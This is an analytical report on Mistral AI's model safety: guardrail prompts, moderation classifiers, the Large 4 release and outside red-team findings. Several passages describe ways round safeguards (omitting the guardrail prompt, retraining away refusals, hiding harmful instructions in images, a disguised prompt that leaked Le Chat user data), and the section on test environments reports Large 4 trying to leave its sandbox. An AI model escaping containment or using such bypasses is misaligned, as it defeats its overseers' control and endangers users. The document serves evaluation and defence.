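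This task was harder than Mistral's. Every answer in the collection responded to a dangerous request, and many of the safe ones were refusals or warnings that mentioned the danger. A moderator that reacts mainly to the topic will flag a refusal to explain bomb-making, which probably accounts for many of the false alarms. When Vidgen and colleagues showed the moderator only the 100 unsafe requests, it flagged 89. That is closer to the result in Mistral's paper, but the test included no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often the moderator would flag those by mistake.

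How well a guardrail prompt works also depends on the categories it lists. The example prompt in Mistral's documentation includes military matters and the operation of water and energy systems under "physical harm", and gambling and payday lending under "economic harm". A newspaper or a water company that copied this list would block much of its own work, though Mistral tells customers to adjust the prompt to their own use.

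By 2025, asking a general language model to moderate had become a common technique. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared such moderators, including Mistral Large, using a simple prompt, a detailed list of harms and rules, and a version that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers concluded that stronger protection often makes a system less usable, and that these moderators typically take five to ten times as long as dedicated classifiers. They work for Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrail product was in the comparison, so their view of rival methods calls for some caution. Mistral has offered its own dedicated classifier since November 2024.

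### Leaving the prompt out

XSTest also shows how a guardrail prompt differs from safety tuning in practice. With no system prompt, Mistral's model fully answered 128 of the 200 unsafe requests. Llama 2 fully answered none, because its safety tuning was in the weights.

Someone who wants harmful answers can leave out the guardrail prompt, which takes no money or technical skill. Removing safety tuning takes a little more effort, because it means retraining the model, editing its weights or finding a copy that someone else has altered. A more common problem may be deployers who have never read the guardrail section of Mistral's paper and assume that a chat model comes with some protection.

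Mistral could have trained the effect of its four-sentence guardrail prompt into the weights, as Meta had done with a safety-minded prompt for Llama 2. Every copy would then have been more cautious by default, but would probably also have refused to discuss fake hospitals in films. A deployer who didn't want that behaviour would have had to change the weights instead of just deleting the prompt.

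## What do Mistral's separate moderation models do?

A moderation classifier, unlike a guardrail prompt, can stop a harmful exchange even if the chat model would have complied. Mistral offers two kinds. The Moderation API, launched in November 2024, runs on Mistral's servers and checks text against a fixed list of categories. Shieldstral, released in August 2026, is an open-weight model that checks text or images against a policy the deployer writes.

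### The Moderation API

In October 2023, Arthur Mensch said that companies like Mistral should supply safety tools to the developers who use their models. Thirteen months later, the company made the classifier it already used in its chatbot, Le Chat, available to developers. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), calls "system level guardrails" critical to protecting the products customers build. Such guardrails are part of the software around the chat model rather than part of its weights.

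The classifier is a version of Ministral 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, that Mistral trained to sort text into nine categories. (Self-reflection used only a prompt.) Mistral trained it on eleven languages in particular, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and charged $0.10 per million tokens, according to the model page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* (2024). The original documentation, Mistral AI's *Moderation*, defines the categories roughly as follows:

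| Category | What the classifier should flag |
|---|---|
| Sexual | Explicit sexual material, but generally not medical or educational information |
| Hate and discrimination | Hostility towards people over characteristics such as race, religion or disability |
| Violence and threats | Text that describes, glorifies, incites or threatens physical violence |
| Dangerous and criminal content | Promotion of, or instructions for, crimes and extremely hazardous acts |
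| Self-harm | Promotion, plans or methods of self-injury, suicide or eating disorders |
| Health | Detailed or tailored medical advice, or an attempt to get it |
| Financial | The same for financial advice |
| Law | The same for legal advice |
| Personal information | Requests for, or disclosure of, names, addresses, phone numbers and the like |

Several of these categories cover things that most people wouldn't call harmful. A parent who asks how much ibuprofen to give a 20-kilogram child is seeking tailored medical advice, so the message fits the health category whether or not the answer would be correct. A bank might want its chatbot to block that question, while a pharmacy would have to turn the category off. A newspaper's court report could also count as text that describes violence.

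Customers can send the classifier either raw text or a conversation. In a conversation, it classifies only the last message but uses the earlier ones as context. The context matters because a reply like "Yes, all of them at once" is harmless after a question about closing browser tabs but dangerous after one about sleeping pills.

For each category, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict. In Mistral's sample output, a text scores 0.999 for violence and less than 0.001 for every other category. Mistral chose the default thresholds that worked best on its internal test set, and customers can set their own. Mistral warns that it intends to keep improving the underlying model, so a threshold that suits one version may need adjusting for the next.

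Mistral published few accuracy figures. For each category, the announcement gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The documentation adds that precision, the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, is between 0.8 and 0.9. Recall, the share of texts in the category that the classifier catches, is between 0.7 and 0.99. So 10 to 20 of every 100 flags are wrong, and the classifier misses 1 to 30 of every 100 texts it should flag. The recall range is very wide, and a helpline operator would want to know where self-harm falls in it. The figures come from Mistral's internal test set.

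### The 2026 version

Mistral has since deprecated the 2024 classifier. Its replacement, `mistral-moderation-2603`, has eleven categories, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411*. Mistral split "dangerous and criminal content" into two categories and added "jailbreaking". Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* lists the new classifier as free.

The Custom Guardrails that replaced the `safe_prompt` setting also use this classifier. A customer adds a few lines to a request to set a threshold for each category, and a threshold of 1 turns the category off. If the message scores too high, Mistral's server returns an error instead of an answer. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a setting, `block_on_error`, that blocks the request if the moderation service itself fails, which implies that the request otherwise goes through unchecked.

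Custom Guardrails check only the input to the chat model. They would probably catch a blunt request for a bomb recipe, but they would miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. To check answers, a customer has to call the Moderation API separately and write the code that acts on the result. This is a notable gap in the option Mistral recommends, because the best outside evidence for its classifiers comes from a system that moderated outputs.

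### What output moderation did for Mistral Large

That evidence is from AILuminate, a safety test that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons released in December 2024. It covers twelve hazards, including violent crime, hate, suicide, defamation and unqualified professional advice. MLCommons tests a system with prompts that imitate malicious or vulnerable users, and specialised evaluator models flag the answers that violate its standard. It then compares the share of violating answers with a reference that combines the results of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

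The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* include two Mistral models, each tested with and without output moderation:

| Grade | Violating answers | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | None |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | **Mistral Large 24.11 and Ministral 8B with output moderation**, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini |
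| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | **Mistral Large 24.11 and Ministral 8B without it** |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | OLMo 7B |

The two Mistral models were the only ones graded Fair without output moderation, but adding it raised them to Good, the same grade as GPT-4o. The grades are too coarse to show how much the filter helped, though. A move from Fair to Good could mean that violating answers fell to a sixth of what they were (from 3 times the reference rate to 0.5 times), or that they fell only slightly, crossing the boundary at 1.5 times. Both models moved up despite their very different sizes, which is somewhat reassuring.

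MLCommons calls the moderated versions "recipes", a term that MLCommons uses for models and other safeguards set up according to the developer's instructions. The filter was therefore presumably Mistral's own. A tutorial, Mistral AI's *Implementing System-Level Guardrails with Mistral API*, gives an idea of what such a recipe may look like:

1. The chat model writes several answers to the same message (three in the tutorial's main run).
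2. The classifier scores each answer in all nine categories, and the program keeps the highest of the nine as that answer's risk score.
3. The user receives the answer with the lowest risk score.
4. If even that score is 0.2 or higher, the user receives a fixed apology instead.

Writing several answers means that one bad draft doesn't have to lead to a refusal, though it requires generating and checking three answers for every one the user sees. But with all nine categories on, a good answer to a legal question may well be replaced by the apology. The tutorial tells customers to choose the categories and threshold that suit them.

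AILuminate would not penalise that apology, because its grade counts only violating answers, not harmless requests that were blocked. One of its twelve hazards is specialised advice without a disclaimer. A classifier that blocks all tailored medical, financial and legal advice should do very well on that hazard, but it would also block answers with adequate disclaimers. A result on the safe prompts in XSTest would have shown some of this overblocking. AILuminate's prompts are also artificial and come one at a time, so its grades don't cover a user who leads the model towards something harmful over a long conversation.

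Mistral Large with output moderation did better in French, receiving a grade of Very Good in MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*. The French results don't include the model without moderation, so we can't tell from them how much the filter helped. The grades are also a weak guide to absolute safety. For indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, the boundaries between grades are at 90.3%, 45.2% and 15.1%, which is consistent with 3 times, 1.5 times and half of a reference rate of about 30%. A system could apparently be graded Very Good in this category while giving a violating answer to one prompt in seven.

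### How Shieldstral works

The Moderation API has a fixed list of categories, but deployers disagree about what counts as harmful. Users of a security research tool, for example, may need instructions for breaking into a computer. Shieldstral lets a deployer describe in ordinary language what to look for. Mistral released the model's weights on 4 August 2026 under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence as Mistral 7B. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) states that it runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

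Each check has three parts, which the software combines into one prompt. An example from Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* concerns a learning platform for children:

1. The instruction sets the context and how strict to be. Here it tells the model that it is moderating content for a children's educational platform.
2. The query is a single yes-or-no question about the policy. This one asks whether the user's request could lead to language or themes unsuitable for children under 10.
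3. The document is the content to judge, which can be a message, an answer, both together, or an image with or without text. Here, a user asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people.

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. Shieldstral's software looks only at the logits for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a score:

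score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The scary story scored 0.531. Mistral doesn't give the two logits, but 1.124 for "yes" and 1.000 for "no" would produce this result, since e^1.124 is about 3.08, e^1.000 is about 2.72, and 3.08 / (3.08 + 2.72) is 0.531. The score depends only on the difference between the logits. It is 0.5 if they are equal and about 0.88 if "yes" is higher by 2.

The deployer then chooses a threshold. The platform flags the scary story at the default of 0.5 and at a stricter 0.3, but not at a more lenient 0.7. To see the trade-off, suppose the platform receives three harmful messages that score 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, and three harmless ones that score 0.55, 0.35 and 0.05.

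| Threshold | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold classifies all six messages correctly, because one harmless message scores higher than one of the harmful ones. Only a better classifier, or perhaps a better question, could fix that. A children's platform would probably choose a threshold of 0.3 and accept that it would block some monster stories.

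Whether a message gets through can depend on how the deployer words the question. Mistral's documentation includes a message that insults someone and warns that they will get "what's coming to you". It scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech, so a deployer who asked only about hate speech would let it through.

### How Mistral trained it

Shieldstral has to answer the specific question it is given about a text, not just detect unpleasant content. In the *Shieldstral* technical report, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe training it to do this with contrastive pairs. In one pair, both examples use a text that encourages someone to wait until people are asleep and set the place on fire. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is whether the text encourages physical violence, and "no" when the question is about a neighbouring category that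 the text doesn't violate. A model that had only learned to recognise alarming text would get the second question wrong.

Another language model wrote 4.4 million of these examples by turning safe texts into harmful ones. They were a small part of the training data, which also included 45.2 million text examples from public safety datasets and 4.5 million examples with images. The public datasets were inconsistent in their categories and labels, so the team rewrote everything as yes-or-no questions and used a language model to find and remove examples that seemed mislabeled.

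The team trained one version on public data alone and another on public and generated data together. The first did slightly better on a standard benchmark, and the second did much better at telling similar policies apart. The final model is a weighted blend of their parameters, 0.6 of the second version and 0.3 of the first, with 0.1 of an ordinary Ministral instruct model to help it follow instructions. On a validation set of closely related policies, the effect on the two kinds of error was large:

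| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B before safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final blend | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. The public-data version missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated data fixed most of these misses but caused many more false alarms. Blending the versions removed most of the false alarms but lowered recall somewhat. The original Ministral, without this training, never flagged anything, so a deployer couldn't have got the same result by sending it these questions.

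### Mistral's test results

All of Shieldstral's published scores come from Mistral. Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with ten other classifiers on 16 benchmarks, including SimpleSafetyTests and the answers from XSTest.

| Test | Shieldstral (3B), F1 | Strongest named rival, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety, average | 84.9% | 84.9% (gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B) |
| Images, with or without text, average | 83.8% | 77.6% (OmniGuard, 7B) |
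| Adapting to new policies | 91.3% | 94.1% (gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B) |

These are strong results for such a small model, but the release announcement slightly oversells them. According to its summary, Shieldstral "outperforms models up to 7x its size". The only rival of about that size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, tied with it on text and beat it on new policies. The subtitle's word, "matches", is fairer. Shieldstral does answer faster, because it produces a single token while OpenAI's model writes out its reasoning first.

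Mistral also designed the test of new policies. It took sensible precautions, such as writing a separate set of categories and using different language models to generate the examples, but ten of the twelve broad categories still have a rough counterpart in the training data. The test is therefore better evidence of how the model handles familiar harms that have been reworded and regrouped than of how it handles a policy unlike anything in training, such as a company's rule against discussing its competitors.

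Shieldstral can also perform worse on broad questions than on narrow ones. Its F1 was 90.8% for genocide and 91.9% for violent threats, but only 72.6% for "mass violence", which covers both. Deployers would probably get better results from several specific questions than from one general one, though each extra question requires another run of the model.

Shieldstral's performance also varies by language. On users' messages, its F1 score was 91.4% in English, 85.6% in French, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. OpenAI's model scored 78.5% on the Indonesian messages. Shieldstral did much better on chatbot answers in Indonesian, at 94.1%, so a deployer working in that language has a good reason to check answers as well as requests.

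### What someone who downloads a model gets

Mistral Large 24.11 received its Good grade on AILuminate when run with a filter. Mistral also published the weights of this 123-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, with Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411*, but the download doesn't include the filter. MLCommons graded the model Fair without the filter, testing it through Mistral's API rather than from the downloaded weights. Unless Mistral adds some other safeguard to the API by default, the Fair grade is the better guide to how the downloaded model will behave.

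A deployer can still send messages from a downloaded model to the Moderation API. But many organisations run models on their own machines so that their users' messages don't go to another company, and a hosted filter isn't much use to them. Shieldstral suits them better because it runs on the deployer's own hardware. Mistral offers no hosted version, and the download is about 7 gigabytes. Its behaviour changes only when the deployer installs a new version, so a carefully chosen threshold stays valid as long as the traffic stays similar.

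Deployers decide whether to use Shieldstral, as they do with a guardrail prompt. Those who use it have to write the policy questions, choose thresholds, and program what happens when it flags a message.

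## What has Mistral reported about safety since 2023?

A deployer who uses neither a guardrail prompt nor a classifier relies on whatever safety tuning Mistral put into the weights. Mistral's clearest statements about how its models behave without these safeguards came with Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. It released dozens of models in between, and what it published about them is scattered across announcements, model cards, papers and a governance page.

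### December 2023

Mistral released Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, the second version of its first chat model, in December 2023. Users found that it refused more requests than the first version, although Mistral had not announced any safety tuning.

In the same month, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open-weight model. In the announcement, it told developers whose applications needed strong moderation that they could prompt Mixtral to avoid some kinds of output, or use preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. It said that without such a prompt, the model would follow whatever instructions it received. This was more useful to deployers than the note on Mistral 7B because it described the default behaviour and offered two remedies. Mistral also compared Mixtral with Llama 2 on tests of social bias, but those tests measure stereotyping, not how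 a model handles dangerous requests.

Mistral had used preference tuning on the chat version of Mixtral. If it did the same for v0.2, the extra refusals may have come from training pairs in which the cautious answer was marked as better. Different fine-tuning data could also explain them. Either way, a deployer who swapped one version for the other got a different balance of refusals without notice.

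### Models and tools, 2024 to early 2026

Mistral AI's changelog lists new models and features from January 2024 to October 2026. Its model entries give capabilities, context lengths and prices but no safety test results, though few people would expect to find them in a changelog. Two entries are labeled "security". In September 2024, Mistral fixed a weakness in its chatbot, Le Chat, after the researchers Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes reported that a disguised prompt could leak a user's personal data. In August 2025, it changed how its servers send answers because Microsoft researchers had found that the length of each piece of text could reveal information about the conversation. Mistral credited the researchers in both cases. The fixes protect users of its hosted services but do not make its downloadable models more cautious.

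The dates also show how often Mistral's safety work reached customers as a separate tool around the time of a model release:

| Model | Release | Safety information or tools from around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | December 2023 | No announcement of the refusals that users noticed |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Advice on prompting for moderation; bias tests |
| Mistral Large 24.11 and Pixtral Large | 18 November 2024 | Moderation API, 12 days earlier |
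| Mistral Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | Governance page with the model's legal classification and a documentation archive |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16 March 2026 | New moderation classifier and Custom Guardrails, four days earlier |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 (preview), 29 October (weights) | Partner testing, a refusal rate, a warning to people who host the model themselves |

People in the safety field know Mistral's Pixtral models, which accept images as well as text, mainly through an outside report. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) was very critical of the models.

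Mistral's research papers are more informative about how it trains models to solve problems. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) presented the company's first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Mistral trained it with its own reinforcement learning system and did not rely on reasoning examples distilled from existing models. Mistral 7B Instruct may have inherited its refusals from another chatbot, but the less Mistral trains on other models' outputs, the more likely it is that any refusals in its newer models are deliberate. They may still not be, since reinforcement learning starts from a model that may already have learned to refuse.

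Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 with three smaller Ministral 3 models, has 675 billion parameters. Mistral's governance page lists the base and instruct versions with their release dates, status and classification, and offers the documentation as a zip archive. This is more organized than in 2023, when the first people to download Mistral 7B got a file with no explanation. However, NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a model card for customers who run Mistral Large 3 through NVIDIA, lists as "Undisclosed" how Mistral collected and labelled its training and testing data. A deployer can't tell from that card whether the training included examples of refusals.

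In December 2025, the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave Mistral zero on disclosure of which data from its own products it uses in training. The report is part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which had asked for the five largest sources. It quotes Mistral's terms, which allow training on conversations from some Le Chat users who have not opted out, on users' feedback, and on data flagged by automated moderation. The flagged data could be useful for safety tuning because it contains real user requests. The terms don't specify how much of it Mistral uses or whether Mistral has used it to train any model to refuse requests.

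Mistral released two more open-weight models in spring 2026. Mistral Small 4 combines chat, reasoning and programming in one model. In its announcement, Mistral highlighted a 40% cut in the time needed to complete an answer and the ability to serve three times as many requests per second as Small 3. Mistral Medium 3.5 came out in April. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms and documents, its model card sets out technical specifications, programming features, prices and licence terms. Developers need these details to run the model, but deciding whether to offer it to teenagers would require other information.

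Mistral can produce a detailed disclosure when it chooses to. In July 2025 it published a study of the environmental impact of Mistral Large 2, conducted with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency and reviewed by two other consultancies. The study estimated that after 18 months of use the model had generated 20.4 kilotonnes of CO₂ equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. Willison (2026), in *68 posts tagged “mistral”*, a running commentary by a software developer, judged the study more detailed than anything he had seen from the other large AI labs, though he was frustrated that it combined training and everyday use in one figure. A safety study of similar quality would describe the attacks, report the number of failures and name the outside reviewers.

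### The staged release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 has about one trillion parameters, with about 50 billion active at a time. It is far more capable than its predecessor, Large 3. Willison notes that it scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, against 9 for Large 3, and Gerke reports in *Large 4* that it scored 59.9% on a test of multi-step office automation, against 6.3%. A model that can carry out long tasks by itself can do more damage when it accepts a harmful one, so Mistral had more to report on than in 2023.

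Mistral released Large 4 in two steps. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview on its own servers. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the company monitored use of the preview and automatically blocked malicious requests, especially those about cyberattacks. A second, private interface let leading security companies and state authorities test the model's cyber abilities more thoroughly. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* describes this testing as red teaming under real conditions until the end of the month. The partners used the same model with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities.

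Testing a version with fewer barriers was sensible because the model's weights were about to become public, and such a version is closer to what an attacker would have after retraining the model to remove its refusals. Computertrends doesn't explain whether the "extended" capabilities came from extra training. If they didn't, the test wasn't quite the adversarial fine-tuning that Casper and colleagues want developers to report.

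The partners may not have tested exactly the model that the public received. Mistral's reinforcement learning run was "still in flight" when the preview opened, according to a company post quoted in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. The published weights had three more weeks of this training, which Mistral credits with better programming, defensive security work and reasoning. Being able to find a flaw and prove that it is real helps attackers as well as defenders. The change was probably small, at least on the available measure. The model scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's cyber index at preview and 51 at release.

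Mistral had also announced a release date before the tests were finished. CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, a Reuters report from the day of the preview, gave the date as 27 October. The weights appeared on the 29th, according to the Austrian outlet News.at. None of these reports explains the two-day delay or describes a test result that would have led Mistral to hold the weights back.

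News.at names Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, as one of the partners with access to a specialised version. It adds that, according to Mistral, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber capabilities. This doesn't mean that ENISA has endorsed Large 4. News.at reports no findings from either organisation's testing.

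### What does the 96.6% refusal rate measure?

When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, which it called the highest rate among open models. Press accounts disagree about what the figure covers. News.at describes it as the refusal rate for malicious requests about cyberattacks. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), describes it as an average over three public tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm.

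These tests cover much more than hacking. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, only one of which is malware and hacking. The 313 prompts in StrongREJECT include requests for hate speech, disinformation and help with violence. AgentHarm gives a model simulated tools and asks it to carry out harmful multi-step tasks in eleven categories, including cybercrime. If ixbt.com is right, 96.6% is a general refusal rate, and the result on cyberattacks alone could be better or worse.

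The ixbt.com account is probably more accurate. A journalist could easily mistake a general figure for a cyber figure if it appeared in a passage about cybersecurity, but is unlikely to have added the names of three tests in error. Some evidence does support the narrower reading, however. Mistral's October post had already praised the model's "propensity to refuse malicious requests regarding cybersecurity", according to ITPro. Both accounts would be right if Mistral had used only the cyber questions from the three tests. The figure would then rest on far fewer questions, with just ten from JailbreakBench.

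If the 96.6% refusal rate is a simple average of three tests, Large 4 could have refused everything in two of them and only 89.8% in the third. That would matter a great deal if the third test were AgentHarm, because Mistral designed Large 4 to work as an agent. A single refusal rate is also a poor measure of safety on agent tasks, because a model that refuses at the fifth step of a fraud may already have collected the victims' addresses.

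Taken at face value, a 96.6% refusal rate means that the model fails to refuse about one malicious request in 30. This is a large improvement on the first Mistral 7B Instruct, which answered most of the unsafe prompts in XSTest without a guardrail prompt, although the two results aren't directly comparable. Even the higher refusal rate isn't much of an obstacle to someone who can rephrase a request and try again.

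Several other details would change how much the figure means to a deployer:

- Mistral may have tested the model through its own servers, where it was also blocking malicious requests automatically, or it may have tested the bare weights. Only the second result would apply to a downloaded copy.
- JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT can both test plain requests or requests combined with a jailbreak, which are harder for a model to refuse.
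- JailbreakBench also includes 100 harmless requests on similar topics, and a result on those would show how much over-refusal comes with the 96.6%.

News.at points out that all the test results it reports come from Mistral.

### Refusing attackers while helping defenders

The same launch materials promoted Large 4 as a model that refuses less. Mistral reported that the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from security competitions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they declined the tasks. Gerke reports that Large 4 solved 18 of 19 problems within 40 minutes in another competition-style test. Mistral argued that defending software often begins with proving that a flaw is real, and that the safety filters of closed models can prevent this. It also warned that losing access to a model during an incident is itself a security risk.

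A model can refuse more malicious requests than other open models while refusing fewer security tasks than closed ones. Mistral says its safeguards distinguish defensive work from offensive work, but the two often involve the same steps. A company checking its own server and an attacker probing someone else's may both ask for a working demonstration of the same flaw, and the model has only their descriptions to tell them apart. A test made of openly malicious requests doesn't measure how the model responds when the attacker claims to be taking part in a competition.

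Results from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, show how much refusals affect comparisons of cyber ability. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives these scores:

| Model | CyberGym-E2E | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 82% | 51% | 16% | 50 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 79% | 63% | 26% | 56 |
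| GPT-6 Astra (declined some tasks) | 0% | 63% | 37% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (declined some tasks) | 1% | 58% | 27% | 29 |

In CyberGym-E2E, a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then fix it. Large 4 had the highest score of any model. The overall index matches a simple average of the three tests, so near-zero scores on CyberGym-E2E pulled the two closed models far down. On the other two tests, GPT-6 Astra averages 50% and Large 4 about 34%. Large 4 therefore leads the closed models mainly because it is more willing to attempt the tasks. For a security team that can't get a closed model to cooperate, that willingness may matter most. Large 4's refusals also matter, because the scores show that it can reproduce real flaws when it accepts the task.

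According to News.at, Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adapted its safeguards accordingly. It had given no such warning with Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. Deployers would learn more from an estimate of how much easier the model makes attacks, for instance from an experiment in which people of ordinary skill attempt an attack with and without it.

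### Attempts to leave the test environment

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* adds that he described the behaviour as expected.

The remark could cover anything from requesting a blocked web address to exploiting a real flaw in the test software. Journal du Net reports that Mistral built a system that can generate hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, isolated spaces in which the model practises mathematics, programming and finding vulnerabilities. Some attempts would not be surprising, since training that rewards a model for finding weaknesses can also teach it to probe the sandbox around it. To judge how serious this was, outsiders would need to know how many attempts there were, how far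 they got, and whether they became more or less frequent during the last three weeks of training.

CNA reported Stock's comment alongside the experience of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped their testing environments. Those companies restricted access to their most cyber-capable systems, while Mistral went on to publish its weights. By Stock's account, Mistral's containment software seems to have worked, but it is part of Mistral's test set-up. A company that downloads Large 4 and gives it access to a terminal and a network has to build its own sandbox, and a description of what the model had tried would help it build a better one.

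### What Mistral told people who download Large 4

According to ixbt.com, Mistral warned that the safeguards on its servers do not automatically come with the open weights, and that teams running the model themselves have to add their own. This warning is similar to the 2023 disclaimer about Mistral 7B Instruct, but the timing was better, since Mistral added that disclaimer only after outsiders had published the model's answers. The model's default behavior is presumably better too, if the refusal rate reflects training and not just the filter on Mistral's servers.

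According to the same report, Mistral adjusts its safeguards using data from live monitoring. These adjustments can help only customers of the hosted service. Stock told Journal du Net that publishing the weights guarantees continued access, because it is much harder to cut people off from a model that has been copied all over the internet. It is equally hard to correct those copies if Mistral later finds through monitoring that a phrasing gets past the refusals.

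Restricting the specialised version to selected partners also protects less than it would with a closed model, because outsiders can try to train the refusals out of the published weights. The model's size means this takes far more equipment than it did for Mistral 7B, but well-funded attackers could afford it. The examples in the model card use eight graphics processors just to run the model.

Mistral has described the later training of Large 4 mostly in terms of ability. Its researchers told Journal du Net about the sandboxes, new reinforcement learning algorithms and a lighter use of distillation than at rival companies, but the article does not cover how they taught the model to refuse. The documentation page for the finished model, dated 5 November, lists its size, context length and prices but no safety results (Mistral, 2026). Deployers would have to run their own tests to find out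 which kinds of harmful request make up the remaining 3.4%.

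## What have outside testers found?

In May 2025 Enkrypt AI reported that two Mistral models were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text about sexually exploiting children. It also reported that they were up to 40 times more likely to give dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information. These ratios became the best-known numbers about the safety of Mistral's models since Röttger's list in 2023, but they are hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

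### How Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral

The two models, Pixtral-12B and Pixtral-Large (25.02), accept images as well as text and answer in text. Enkrypt AI wrote 500 prompts on child sexual exploitation and 200 on CBRN weapons, then turned each one into an image paired with a typed message. The harmful instruction was in the image, so a filter that read only the typed message could have missed it. Reviewers checked the models' answers, and Enkrypt AI reported the share that were unsafe as the attack success rate.

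On average, the models produced harmful content in response to 68% of the prompts. The figure was 90% for CBRN prompts, though it isn't entirely clear what that category covers. The method description lists chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science, but the results section describes the queries as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

The company published only one example from each category, with the dangerous parts blacked out. That is sensible given the subject, but nobody else can repeat the test as a result. In the child-safety example, both models presented their answers as material for preventing abuse but still described grooming techniques.

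Enkrypt AI sells products that detect, remove and monitor risks in AI systems. Its report ends by recommending safety training on red-teaming data, continuous testing, guardrails and monitoring, so the company had a commercial interest in alarming results. The comparison may also be somewhat uneven, because Mistral's customers had to call its moderation classifier separately at the time. Enkrypt probably tested the Pixtral models without it, while OpenAI and Anthropic may run filters that an outside tester can't see.

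### How low was the baseline?

A ratio of 60 can describe very different situations. If one model gives unsafe answers to 60% of adversarial prompts and another to 1%, the ratio is 60. It is also 60 if the rates are 0.6% and 0.01%. Over 10,000 prompts, the worse model gives 6,000 unsafe answers in the first case and only 60 in the second.

The text of Enkrypt AI's report gives no failure rates for GPT-4o or Claude, but its ratios imply upper limits. Even if Pixtral-Large had failed on all 500 child-safety prompts, a model 60 times safer would have failed on at most 1.7% of them, or 8 prompts. If Pixtral-Large's rate was close to the 68% average, the closed models gave about 6 unsafe answers each. A ratio based on so few answers is unstable. If Pixtral-Large gave 340 unsafe answers, the ratio would be 57 with 6 unsafe answers from GPT-4o but 38 with 9.

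The CBRN ratio is even less clear. The report's summary gives 40 for both Pixtral models, but a later passage gives 18 for Pixtral-Large alone. If the Pixtral rate was 90%, the baseline would be about 2% at a ratio of 40 and 5% at a ratio of 18, a difference of five or six answers out of 200.

The ratios compare Pixtral with a very low baseline, but its own rates are also high in absolute terms. A deployer would learn more from knowing that 68% of these attacks worked than from knowing that Pixtral did 60 times worse than GPT-4o.

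### Mistral's reply

Davies (2025), in the Euronews article *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, quoted a Mistral spokesperson as saying that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety". The spokesperson called red teaming for child sexual exploitation material essential, said that Mistral was partnering on it with Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, and promised to examine the report in detail.

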